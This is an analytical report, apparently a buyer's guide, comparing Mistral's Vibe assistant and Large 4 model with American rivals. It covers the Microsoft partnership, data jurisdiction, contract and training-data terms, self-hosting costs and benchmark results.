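### Microsoft as Mistral's partner

Microsoft competes with Mistral for office customers, but it is also an investor in Mistral and sells its models. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would spend billions of dollars on computing capacity that Mistral is adding in Europe. Microsoft needs the capacity for its cloud and AI services, and its commitment helps Mistral pay for the expansion. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, according to Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's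 European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Microsoft did not buy a new stake in Mistral in the deal.

The companies also agreed to sell to businesses together. Two Mistral models, Medium 3.5 and the document reader OCR 4, became available in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for software developers. Customers can run Mistral's models on their own premises through Azure Local, even without an internet connection.

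Microsoft added Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, on 28 May, the day Mistral announced Vibe. Microsoft's *Mistral joins Copilot Studio’s growing lineup of model providers* (2026) calls the model experimental and recommends keeping it out of live business systems during testing. Customers still pay the normal rates for agents they publish with it.

Before a firm can use Mistral's model in Copilot Studio, an administrator has to allow Mistral as a provider in the Microsoft 365 admin center and then turn on outside models in a second admin center. Each user also needs a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

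When Copilot Studio uses Mistral's model, customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems because Mistral hosts the model. Microsoft's *Connect to Mistral's AI models* states that Microsoft's data protection terms, service guarantees and promises about where data stays don't apply. Mistral's terms apply instead. Microsoft promoted the model to customers in the European Union partly because it keeps data processing in the region, and in June Microsoft listed it as running within Europe for European customers outside the UK. But a European firm that needs a binding commitment to process its data in Europe has to look for it in Mistral's terms.

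### Getting Mistral's models without Vibe

A firm that wants its office staff to chat with a Mistral model should still consider Vibe first. In November, Directions on Microsoft said Copilot offered a choice of Anthropic or OpenAI models. Microsoft offers Mistral's models mainly in tools for building agents and software, so someone at the firm would have to build a chat tool first.

Copilot Studio would suit a firm that already pays for Copilot and wants to try Mistral's model in its own agent, such as one that answers staff questions about travel expenses. If Microsoft still labels the model experimental, the firm should use a different model for anything it depends on.

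Foundry makes more sense for a firm with programmers. For example, the programmers could use OCR 4 to read scanned invoices and send the results to the accounting system. The firm would not need a Vibe seat for each person who uses the finished software. In *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, Patience (2026) reports that customers can connect the models to their own documents and tune them, but that in July they could not use Foundry for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

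Patience also cautions that Microsoft offers Mistral's models alongside its own and those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer who asks Microsoft for an AI system may get a different model unless it specifies Mistral's. Buying through Azure also keeps an American company in the supply chain, which matters for firms that choose Mistral for its European ownership.

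## European ownership, data control and self-hosting

European ownership matters most to customers such as banks and public bodies, which have to account for where their data goes. Suppose a German bank wants Vibe to summarise loan applications, which contain salaries, debts and family circumstances. Mistral can give the bank a great deal of control over those files, but most of that control requires an Enterprise contract or a model the bank runs itself. A $24.99 Team seat includes little of it.

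### Location, jurisdiction and control

Data location is the country where computers store and process the files. Legal jurisdiction determines whose courts can order the company running those computers to hand over the files. Operational control is the power to decide who can log in, when the software changes and whether it keeps running.

A bank can have European data storage, a European provider or control over its software without having the other two. If it keeps its files in a Frankfurt data centre run by an American cloud company, the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, can still oblige that company to hand over data it controls abroad. A French provider is much harder for American authorities to reach, though perhaps not impossible if it also does business in the United States. But that provider can still change the software or suspend the bank's account.

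| Option | Data location | Jurisdiction | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe in Mistral's cloud | Reportedly the EU by default, but the contract allows transfers | Mainly French and EU law | Mistral |
| Vibe in a private cloud | The region the bank chooses | Depends on who owns the cloud | Shared with the cloud company |
| Vibe on the bank's own servers | The bank's premises | The bank's own country | Mostly the bank |
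| Mistral Large 4 on the bank's own servers, without Vibe | The bank's premises | The bank's own country | The bank |
| An American assistant with European storage | Europe, if the plan includes it | US law applies as well | The American vendor |

### Vibe in Mistral's cloud

Team customers use Vibe on servers that Mistral arranges. *Mistral AI*, an entry in the Europe Alternatives software directory, cites Mistral's help centre for the claim that data stays in the EU by default, with an optional American endpoint for the API. When it introduced Large 4 in October 2026, Mistral promised a European deployment that it would run end to end, under European law and independently of other digital service providers. That promise concerns the model, so the bank should ask whether it extends to the rest of Vibe, such as web search and stored conversations.

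The contract gives Mistral more freedom than "EU by default" suggests. Mistral's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) lets it transfer personal data outside the European Economic Area if it uses safeguards that EU law accepts, such as the European Commission's standard contract clauses. Mistral may also pass data to subprocessors, which are outside companies that handle it on Mistral's behalf. A customer has ten days to object to a new subprocessor and can object only on data protection grounds. If the customer and Mistral can't agree, Mistral can end the contract. The bank should therefore read the current list of subprocessors before signing and subscribe to email updates about it.

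Mistral's standard business terms also became less favourable to customers during 2026. Until September, a customer who objected to a material change could stay on the old terms for up to 12 months. Most customers who reject a change must now stop using the service before it takes effect, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*. The same terms limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Breaches of confidentiality were exempt from that limit until Mistral removed the exception in August, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary. If that summary is right, a firm that had paid $11,994 for 50 Team seats could probably recover no more than that if Mistral leaked its files. A bank negotiating an Enterprise contract could ask for a higher limit.

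### Vibe on the bank's own servers

Enterprise customers can have Vibe installed on their premises or in a private cloud, which is computing capacity that a cloud company reserves for one customer. Mistral can also train a custom model for them, for example on a bank's loan categories and past reports. A private cloud is less work than a server room, but if the bank rents it from Amazon or Microsoft, an American company could again receive an American court order.

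If the bank runs the software on its own servers, the loan files can stay in the building, but the bank takes on work that Mistral would otherwise do. Under the terms that Mistral (2026) published in March for products on customers' infrastructure, the bank configures the servers and fixes their faults, and Mistral accepts no responsibility for outages or lost data.

The bank also remains answerable to Mistral. If its contract limits the number of seats, it has to report every quarter how many it uses. Mistral may audit the bank once a year with ten business days' notice, and the bank has to give the auditors access to its premises and computers. A customer who wants to audit Mistral has to give 90 days' notice and pay for the audit. Mistral may also compile anonymised or aggregated statistics on how the bank uses the product. A bank that wants no data to leave its network should ask how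 Mistral collects those statistics and whether Vibe can run without an outside connection.

Connectors can undo much of the benefit of self-hosting. If the bank links its own installation of Vibe to Slack or to SharePoint in Microsoft's cloud, Vibe sends requests to those companies' servers, under their terms. A bank that keeps its loan files in Microsoft 365 has an American supplier whichever assistant it chooses. Self-hosting makes the most difference for documents that the bank also stores itself.

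### What Mistral Large 4 adds

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, so anyone can download the model. Dotson (2026) points out in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* that a company can then run the model behind its own firewall without exposing sensitive data to outsiders. A downloaded copy would keep working if Mistral went bankrupt, changed its prices or was sold to an American company.

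The licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive standard text. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies may use, change, retrain and pass on the model, including commercially. However, companies that sell "Model as a Service", or whose affiliates do, need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. "Model as a Service" means that outsiders reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and largely control its inputs, settings or training data.

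The bank's internal loan assistant needs no such licence, and neither would a product that uses Large 4 for a fixed function, such as sorting invoices. A public IT provider that wants to host the model for dozens of town councils should ask Mistral first. So should a bank planning a chatbot in which customers can type whatever they like, because the licence doesn't specify how much control customers may have over the inputs. A hosting provider could use Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, without asking, because Mistral released it under the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

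Large 4 also needs expensive hardware. The standard version runs on eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to Cornelißen, and a compressed version runs on four B200 or B300 chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* repackages the model for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on a wider range of machines, but even at four bits per parameter it takes up about 500 gigabytes of memory. Such hardware may be reasonable for a bank with its own data centre, but a firm of 50 would spend far more on it than the $11,994 a year it would pay for Vibe Team.

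The bank would then be responsible for updates. Since the preview, Mistral has found that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. The bank would get those improvements only if it installed the new versions.

Open weights also do not show what data a model was trained on. When Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, agreed that the weights helped organisations govern their data locally. But Mistral had not disclosed the training data, and he argued that nobody could properly test the model's compliance without it. The same objection applies to Large 4 unless Mistral documents the training data in the detailed technical report it has promised.

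### The model is only part of Vibe

A bank that downloads Large 4 gets a model that turns text and images into text. It doesn't get Vibe's apps, connectors, scheduled tasks, approval prompts or Admin Panel. To produce the sales manager's Monday report, the bank would have to build or buy software that fetches the figures from Outlook and Slack, runs every week and requests approval before sending anything. It would also need its own login system and audit log.

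Programmers have better self-hosting options than office staff because Vibe's command-line coding tool is open source. Brethof AI's *Mistral Vibe CLI review*, from October 2026, describes running version 3.0.1 through the reviewers' own model server without a Mistral account, though they had to write a configuration file by hand. They used a model in the cloud, so they didn't test the tool entirely offline, but a bank could presumably connect it to its own copy of Large 4 in the same way. Its programmers could then use the coding agent without sending code to Mistral, but its loan officers would still need an Enterprise installation or the bank's own software.

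### Which plans train on customer data

Mistral trains its models on conversations from the Free, Pro and Education plans unless the user opts out. It doesn't train on Enterprise conversations by default, and its documents conflict about the Team plan.

| Plan | Does the vendor train on customer data by default? |
|---|---|
| Vibe Free, Pro and Education | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Vibe Team | Unclear |
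| Vibe Enterprise | No |
| ChatGPT Business | No |
| Claude Team | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No |

Mistral's *Privacy*, a documentation page from May 2026, listed Pro among the plans whose data Mistral didn't train on by default, but the consumer terms contradict it. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service* reproduces a clause that allows training on data from free, Pro and student accounts unless their owners have opted out. Subscribers agree to the terms, so it is safer for Pro users to assume that training is on until they turn it off. Uploaded documents count as training data too.

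The evidence on Team changed several times within a few months. In May, Mistral's business terms put Team in the same group as Free and Pro, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs*. The clause also made Mistral's right to train on such data permanent and irrevocable, so a customer who opted out late couldn't take back what Mistral had already collected. In July, Mistral's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* stated that Team and Enterprise customers were opted out by default. By November, Mistral's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?* named only Enterprise as opted out. An earlier version of that page had named Team as well, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Mistral Le Chat train on your data?*

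Mistral may have changed the rule for Team or only shortened the page. The August revision of the business terms doesn't show which, because it replaced the list of plans with a rule that depends on each product's default setting. A Team administrator can find out what applies to their own firm by checking the switch labelled "Allow your interactions to be used to train our models" in the Admin Panel's Vibe privacy settings.

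Even with the training switch off, Mistral can train on any answer an employee rates with a thumbs up or down, along with the prompt and the rating. This applies to every plan, including Enterprise. A loan officer who gives a summary a thumbs up could let Mistral train on an applicant's salary and debts. The bank should tell its staff not to use those buttons.

Experimental models, which Mistral labels Labs or Preview, are another exception because an opt-out chosen for other Mistral products doesn't apply to them, according to ConductAtlas. According to its summary of the September terms, customers can prevent training on Labs data by activating zero data retention, a setting under which Mistral doesn't keep the data. The simplest option for a bank is to keep customer files out of experimental models.

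### "No Telemetry Mode"

TechRadar praised Vibe Pro for a "No Telemetry Mode" that it said gives subscribers a contractual guarantee against training on their data. Mistral's opt-out instructions don't use that name, and the feature is probably just the setting that turns off training. If so, TechRadar's description is too generous, because subscribers have to turn the protection on and it doesn't cover feedback or content that Mistral's automated moderation flags.

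The name is also misleading, because telemetry usually means data about how people use a program and when it fails. Mistral's data contract for businesses lets it compile statistics from such data even if the customer has opted out of training, but prohibits it from training models on them.

The privacy setting isn't much of a reason to choose Vibe Pro. TechRadar called this level of assurance unusual at $14.99 a month, but free Vibe users have the same switch, and Subger's *AI assistants* describes a similar one for ChatGPT's individual plans.

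The command-line tool's telemetry setting is on by default. Brethof AI found that the tool sends crash reports to Sentry, an American error-tracking company, and sends usage events to Mistral once the user has saved a key. One line in the configuration file turns both off. A bank that chose Mistral to avoid American suppliers should add that line on every programmer's computer before the first session.

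### How the American companies respond

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't train on data from their business plans by default. Subger lists ChatGPT Team, the former name of ChatGPT Business, among the accounts that OpenAI excludes from training. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out training on Claude Team customers' content, and Microsoft promises not to train its foundation models on prompts, answers or company files that Copilot reads. A 50-person firm gets a clearer commitment about training from any of the three than from Vibe Team.

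Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also offer European storage to some extent. In February 2025, Microsoft finished its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process European customers' data in the region. OpenAI introduced European storage the same month for ChatGPT Enterprise, education and API customers, so a firm on ChatGPT Business would need to check whether its plan includes it. Anthropic's models are available in European regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, but companies buy that access separately from Claude Team.

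An American company that stores data in Europe is still subject to American law. Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft France executive, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened. A furniture maker with 50 employees may reasonably decide that the risk is too small to affect its choice, but a central bank or defence ministry has more reason to worry about court orders and about losing access to a service in a political dispute.

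### Who buys control from Mistral

Mistral's best evidence of demand comes from Studio, its developer platform, not Vibe. In a Studio announcement, Mistral named seven customers and partners that use the platform in production: ABANCA, Accenture, Alten, BNP Paribas, Capgemini, CMA CGM and Tata Consultancy Services.

The two banks on the list have different degrees of control. BNP Paribas runs Studio on its own infrastructure because its AI systems handle some of its most sensitive processes. ABANCA, a Spanish bank, runs Studio in its own cloud, but Mistral provides the inference, the computing that produces the model's answers. ABANCA therefore controls the application and its connections to customer data, but the text of each request presumably still goes to Mistral.

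CMA CGM, a French shipping company, uses Studio to release cargo, help customers and process transport orders. The other four companies are weaker evidence because they are consulting and engineering firms that build systems for clients. Alten's statement is also mostly about its plans to build agents on Studio, which it is training its developers to do.

Some of these customers have other ties to Mistral. BNP Paribas took part in its December 2023 funding round, and CMA CGM signed a €100 million partnership with it in April 2025. They do use Studio, but they are not quite the same as customers who compared several vendors and had no stake in the result. None of these examples shows how many office workers use Vibe, or whether any bank runs it on its own servers. A bank considering self-hosting should ask Mistral for a reference customer who already does it.

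Investors valued Mistral at €21 billion, or about $24 billion, in September 2026, up from about €12 billion a year earlier. The valuation covers the whole company, including its models, data centres and custom projects, so it is a poor guide to Vibe's sales. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company had raised roughly $6 billion in three years, according to Dotson, compared with hundreds of billions for other labs.

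Mistral has European, American and South Korean investors. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, bought about 11% of the company in September 2025, after the American funds Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Microsoft holds a small stake, and Samsung Electronics of South Korea bought a stake in September 2026. Mistral is still a French company, which matters more for jurisdiction than the nationality of its minority shareholders. A public body whose rules require European ownership, and not just a European supplier, would need to check the current list of shareholders.

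## How reviewers judged Vibe and its place in the market

Vibe Team, ChatGPT Business and Claude Team cost almost the same per seat, so for a firm choosing between them, price matters less than how often staff would have to correct the tool's work. Reviewers generally liked Vibe's interface and features. Programmers who compared Vibe's models with Anthropic's found Vibe's weaker, and independent test scores support this judgment.

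### The launch coverage

The Decoder summed up the rebrand in May 2026 as "More merger than relaunch". Le Chat already had most of the features, including Deep Research, which searches many sources and writes a report.

The Decoder judged that the change put Vibe in more direct competition with the agents in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. But it noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and the code editor Cursor already let programmers run several agents in parallel. It also found the reuse of the coding tool's name confusing. The article describes no testing, so it helps place Vibe among its rivals but not assess the quality of Vibe's work.

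heise did try the product, on the day after the announcement. Its reporter explored Work mode in the free version, the command-line coding tool on a Linux computer, and the VS Code extension. One ready-made skill argues against the user's ideas and looks for blind spots. Another helps users write skills of their own, though it can't modify the ones Mistral supplies. The quick way to install the command-line tool involves running third-party scripts, which some IT departments forbid, but manual installation is possible.

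A first look like heise's can reveal missing features, such as the communications skill that couldn't use connectors. But the reporter didn't describe giving Vibe a long task and checking the result, so the article is little help to an accountant who wants to know whether Vibe would get the figures right.

### Several weeks on the Pro plan

TechRadar's reviewer spent longer with Vibe than heise's, using the Pro plan for several weeks before the review appeared in July, for tasks that included research, drafting documents and coding. The reviewer was pleasantly surprised by how efficiently Work mode handled complex research requests. It collected material from connected sources and produced a structured draft in Canvas in a single run.

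In Code mode, the reviewer asked for a simple connection to another program's API. The agent wrote the code, tested it and prepared a draft pull request, but the reviewer had to give it extra directions twice. The review also mentions drawbacks for a small firm: newcomers get little guidance on the agent features, and Pro customers have no live chat or phone support.

This is good evidence that Vibe could do everyday work for one person, but weak evidence of how it compares with its rivals, because the reviewer didn't report giving ChatGPT or Claude the same tasks. A simple API connection is also an easy job for a coding agent. Vibe has changed since then, too: Mistral has been merging Chat and Work since September, and Mistral Large 4 came out in October.

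At least one of TechRadar's prices looks wrong. It listed Mistral Large 3 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, whereas Mistral's pricing page gave $0.50 and $1.50 for "Mistral Large". This was presumably Large 3, since Large 4 costs $0.70 and $2.10. If so, TechRadar understated Mistral's price advantage. It compared the $6 output price with $15 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, but the correct price was a tenth of theirs. The apparent mistake is also a reason to be cautious about TechRadar's estimate of the free allowance.

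### Programmers on the command-line tool

Pedal Assist Coding's *Vibin' and Koverin'* (2026) is a programmer's account of a weekend in June with the command-line tool and Mistral Medium 3.5. The author rated the tool's interface in the same range as Claude Code's but found the model disappointing, closer to Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, than to the larger Sonnet. The author found the model usable with "pretty strong guardrails" but said it struggled without detailed instructions. The account doesn't list tasks or failures, but it judges the tool and the model separately, which TechRadar's review doesn't.

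Brethof AI liked the tool too and recommended version 3.0.1 in October, partly because users can switch approval modes while the agent is working. Its reviewers didn't test Mistral's hosted plans, so the recommendation doesn't cover those plans.

In their test, version 3.0.1 edited files without asking by default. Mistral may have changed the setting after heise's test in May, which could explain why heise and Mistral's documentation disagree about file edits.

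### Which model Vibe runs

Test scores apply to individual models rather than to Vibe as a whole, and Mistral doesn't appear to list which models each plan uses. Medium 3.5 was the main model at launch, and TechRadar's list in July also included Large 3, Small 3.1 and specialised models for reasoning and code. Mistral now demonstrates Vibe with Large 4, but Free, Pro, Team and Enterprise users may not all get it.

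A firm should therefore check which model its trial accounts use, because the models differ greatly. Large 3 scored 9 on a widely used index of model ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*. Large 4 has scored 26 or 38 on the same index, depending on the version. Reviews from May to July may underrate what Vibe can do with Large 4.

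### Independent scores for Mistral Large 4

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In the main coding test, FrontierCode, graders assess whether the software's maintainers would accept the agent's change. Artificial Analysis keeps the questions or answers private for 60% of the index, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

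Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of AI models, recorded a score of 26 for Large 4 on 2 November. The newest scores for American models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Score on version 5 | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Above 62, the highest | 17 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 17 November |
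| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 17 November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | 17 November |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | 27 October |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 | 2 November |

Large 4 is 36 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra and 10 points behind Anthropic's small model. The American models earned these scores at their highest effort settings, which use the most computing time, so office staff may rarely see that performance. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which was still nine points above Large 4's score.

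A $20 seat doesn't always include the best model either. Claude Team's Standard users have to buy credits to use Fable. But ChatGPT Business's Standard seats include limited use of GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 in October. A firm can get a model with more than twice Large 4's score for one cent more per seat than Vibe Team costs.

The index is only a rough guide to office work. A quarter of it is science, Large 4's weakest category at 13 out of 100. Without science, the model's average would rise only to about 30, so science explains little of the gap. Raschka also notes that most of the tests are in English. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU, so a firm that works in French or Polish should compare the products in that language.

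The cost of a weaker model depends on how much time people spend correcting it. The coding session priced earlier costs roughly $5 less with Large 4 than with Claude Opus 5. If a programmer's time costs the firm $60 an hour, five extra minutes of corrections would cancel the saving. A firm comparing Team seats doesn't get that saving at all, as long as everyone stays within the included usage.

Staff would have to check the work of an American assistant too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

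### Mistral's comparisons with other open-weight models

Mistral presents Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding, but its figures from 29 October show only small leads. On FrontierCode, which has 132 tasks, Large 4 scored 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 19.3%, a difference of about half a task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Large 4 scored 41% and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, scored 40%.

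Mistral's claim is stronger on efficiency. Large 4 scored 48% on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, about the same as GLM-5.3, but used 47% fewer tokens per task, which matters to firms that pay by the token.

These percentages shouldn't be compared with the American scores, because the testers used different set-ups. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3% on FrontierCode in Mistral's chart and 28% when Artificial Analysis ran the test. The Coding Agent Index has a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 67 and Claude Fable 5.1 70 in September, but it probably used an earlier version of the index than Mistral did.

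Mistral's own figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. On 6 October, Mistral reported a Coding Agent Index score of 49.8% for the preview of Large 4. The index is the average of three tests. The final model scored 13 points higher on one of them, Terminal-Bench, yet its overall score was slightly lower. Either it did worse on the other two tests or the two sets of figures come from different test set-ups.

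Mistral also left out Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong competitor from the Chinese company Moonshot. The omission was fair at the time because Moonshot hadn't released the model's weights by 27 October, but Kimi scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, 20 points more than Large 4.

Surge, a company that collects human ratings of AI models, ran the comparison most relevant to a buyer of Vibe. Its graders saw two answers to the same coding request without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to the older Kimi K3 in 64% of cases, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56%, but to Claude Opus 5.5 in only 22%. Mistral published these results itself, so they are unlikely to be biased against Large 4. But the graders didn't have to maintain the code, and a long agent session can go wrong in ways that a single answer can't.

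### From office agent to "chonky codebases"

At the launch in May, Mistral promoted office work and coding about equally, and The Decoder treated Work mode as the most important part. Since then, Mistral has promoted coding more prominently than office work.

The desktop app of 17 November was the first clear step. Cornelißen described it as Mistral's counterpart to OpenAI's Codex app and Claude Desktop. The app gives each task its own working copy of the repository, so one agent can fix the shop's discount code in one copy while another updates the checkout page in a different copy. Programmers can review the changes in the same window. Cornelißen judged that Mistral had caught up with its rivals on features but not on model quality. The article relies on Mistral's documentation and describes no test, so Cornelißen's verdict on features covers only whether they exist, not how well they work.

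By early December, Mistral's product page called Vibe "The coding agent for chonky codebases". *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) traces the joke to June, when Mistral's fans on Reddit and X invented a model called "Le Chaton Fat" with 30 trillion parameters and a speed measured in meows per second. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, played along, and a cartoon cat appeared on Vibe's website. Mistral later nicknamed Large 4 "le Chonk", after internet slang for a very fat cat.

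In the demonstration below the slogan, a user asks Vibe to fix a security flaw that let outsiders steal login credentials from a document-preview service. Vibe finds the flaw, writes eight new tests and opens a pull request. The job is realistic and useful, but it is a limited test of how Vibe handles a large codebase, because the user tells Vibe which folder to look in and the fix changes only three files. A harder test would be a bug whose cause is several folders away from where it appears.

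*Mistral Vibe Coding Agent Review* (Ganglani, 2026) reports a week-long test of Vibe's VS Code extension and Claude Code on the same tasks. The summary describes the author as the tester, but Ganglani discloses in the text that a developer named Joeri did the testing. Vibe and Claude Code were about even in chat, but Vibe did worse on most nontrivial coding tasks.

Joeri blamed Mistral's models, not the amount of code Vibe could take in. If that is right, the slogan addresses the easier half of the problem. An agent can read a large repository and still make a change in the wrong place, and such mistakes add up over dozens of steps.

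This is the closest any of the reviews comes to a controlled comparison, because the same person gave both products the same work. But it is one programmer's judgement, reported secondhand and without scores. Ganglani says the Claude model was Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic already had Sonnet 5.5 by October. If Joeri used the older model, the gap between Vibe and Anthropic's current models could be wider.

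Ganglani also reports that Vibe has no subagents (helper agents for parts of a task) and no plan mode. Mistral's launch announcement lists subagents and a plan that users can edit before the agent starts, but it describes the command-line tool. Ganglani used the VS Code extension, so both accounts could be correct. A firm whose programmers want these features should also try the command-line tool before ruling Vibe out.

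### Favourable and sceptical views of the strategy

TechRadar called the rebrand "a meaningful change, not just a naming exercise", while The Decoder saw mostly a merger of existing features. Both descriptions can be right, because a customer who had last looked at Le Chat in 2024 would find a very different product, but a subscriber from early May already had most of it.

Reviewers disagree more about the model. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) concluded in October that Large 4 couldn't compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but stood out among open-weight ones. It described the cost of running the model as its biggest flaw. That criticism dates from the preview, and Mistral has since reported that the model uses 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench. Maier called the final version "Big, Open and Mid-Pack".

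Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that the preview scored 38 points on the older version of the Intelligence Index. This made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but it was behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The result would appeal more to a customer who wants a European model than to one who simply wants the best model to run on its own servers.

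The main argument for Vibe is independence from American suppliers. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes Mistral's pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. *Mistral AI 2026* (Codina, 2026), a Spanish guide to using Mistral, calls it a solid alternative to an American oligopoly. Cornelißen thought the desktop app was worth testing for teams that want a European coding agent, and suggested starting with sessions on the programmer's own computer.

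The argument about losing access is much stronger for a downloaded copy of Large 4 than for Vibe, because a Vibe Team subscriber depends on Mistral much as a ChatGPT Business subscriber depends on OpenAI.

Ganglani advises firms to use Vibe if their code can't legally leave the EU, and otherwise to wait a quarter before leaving Claude Code. But Mistral's standard contract allows some transfers outside Europe. Waiting seems sensible for programmers, since Mistral's models have improved quickly and trying Pro again for a month costs only $14.99. Office staff have less reason to wait. Joeri found the two products about even in chat, and TechRadar was happy with Work mode even before Large 4 came out, so a firm that mainly wants research and reports could reasonably test Vibe now.
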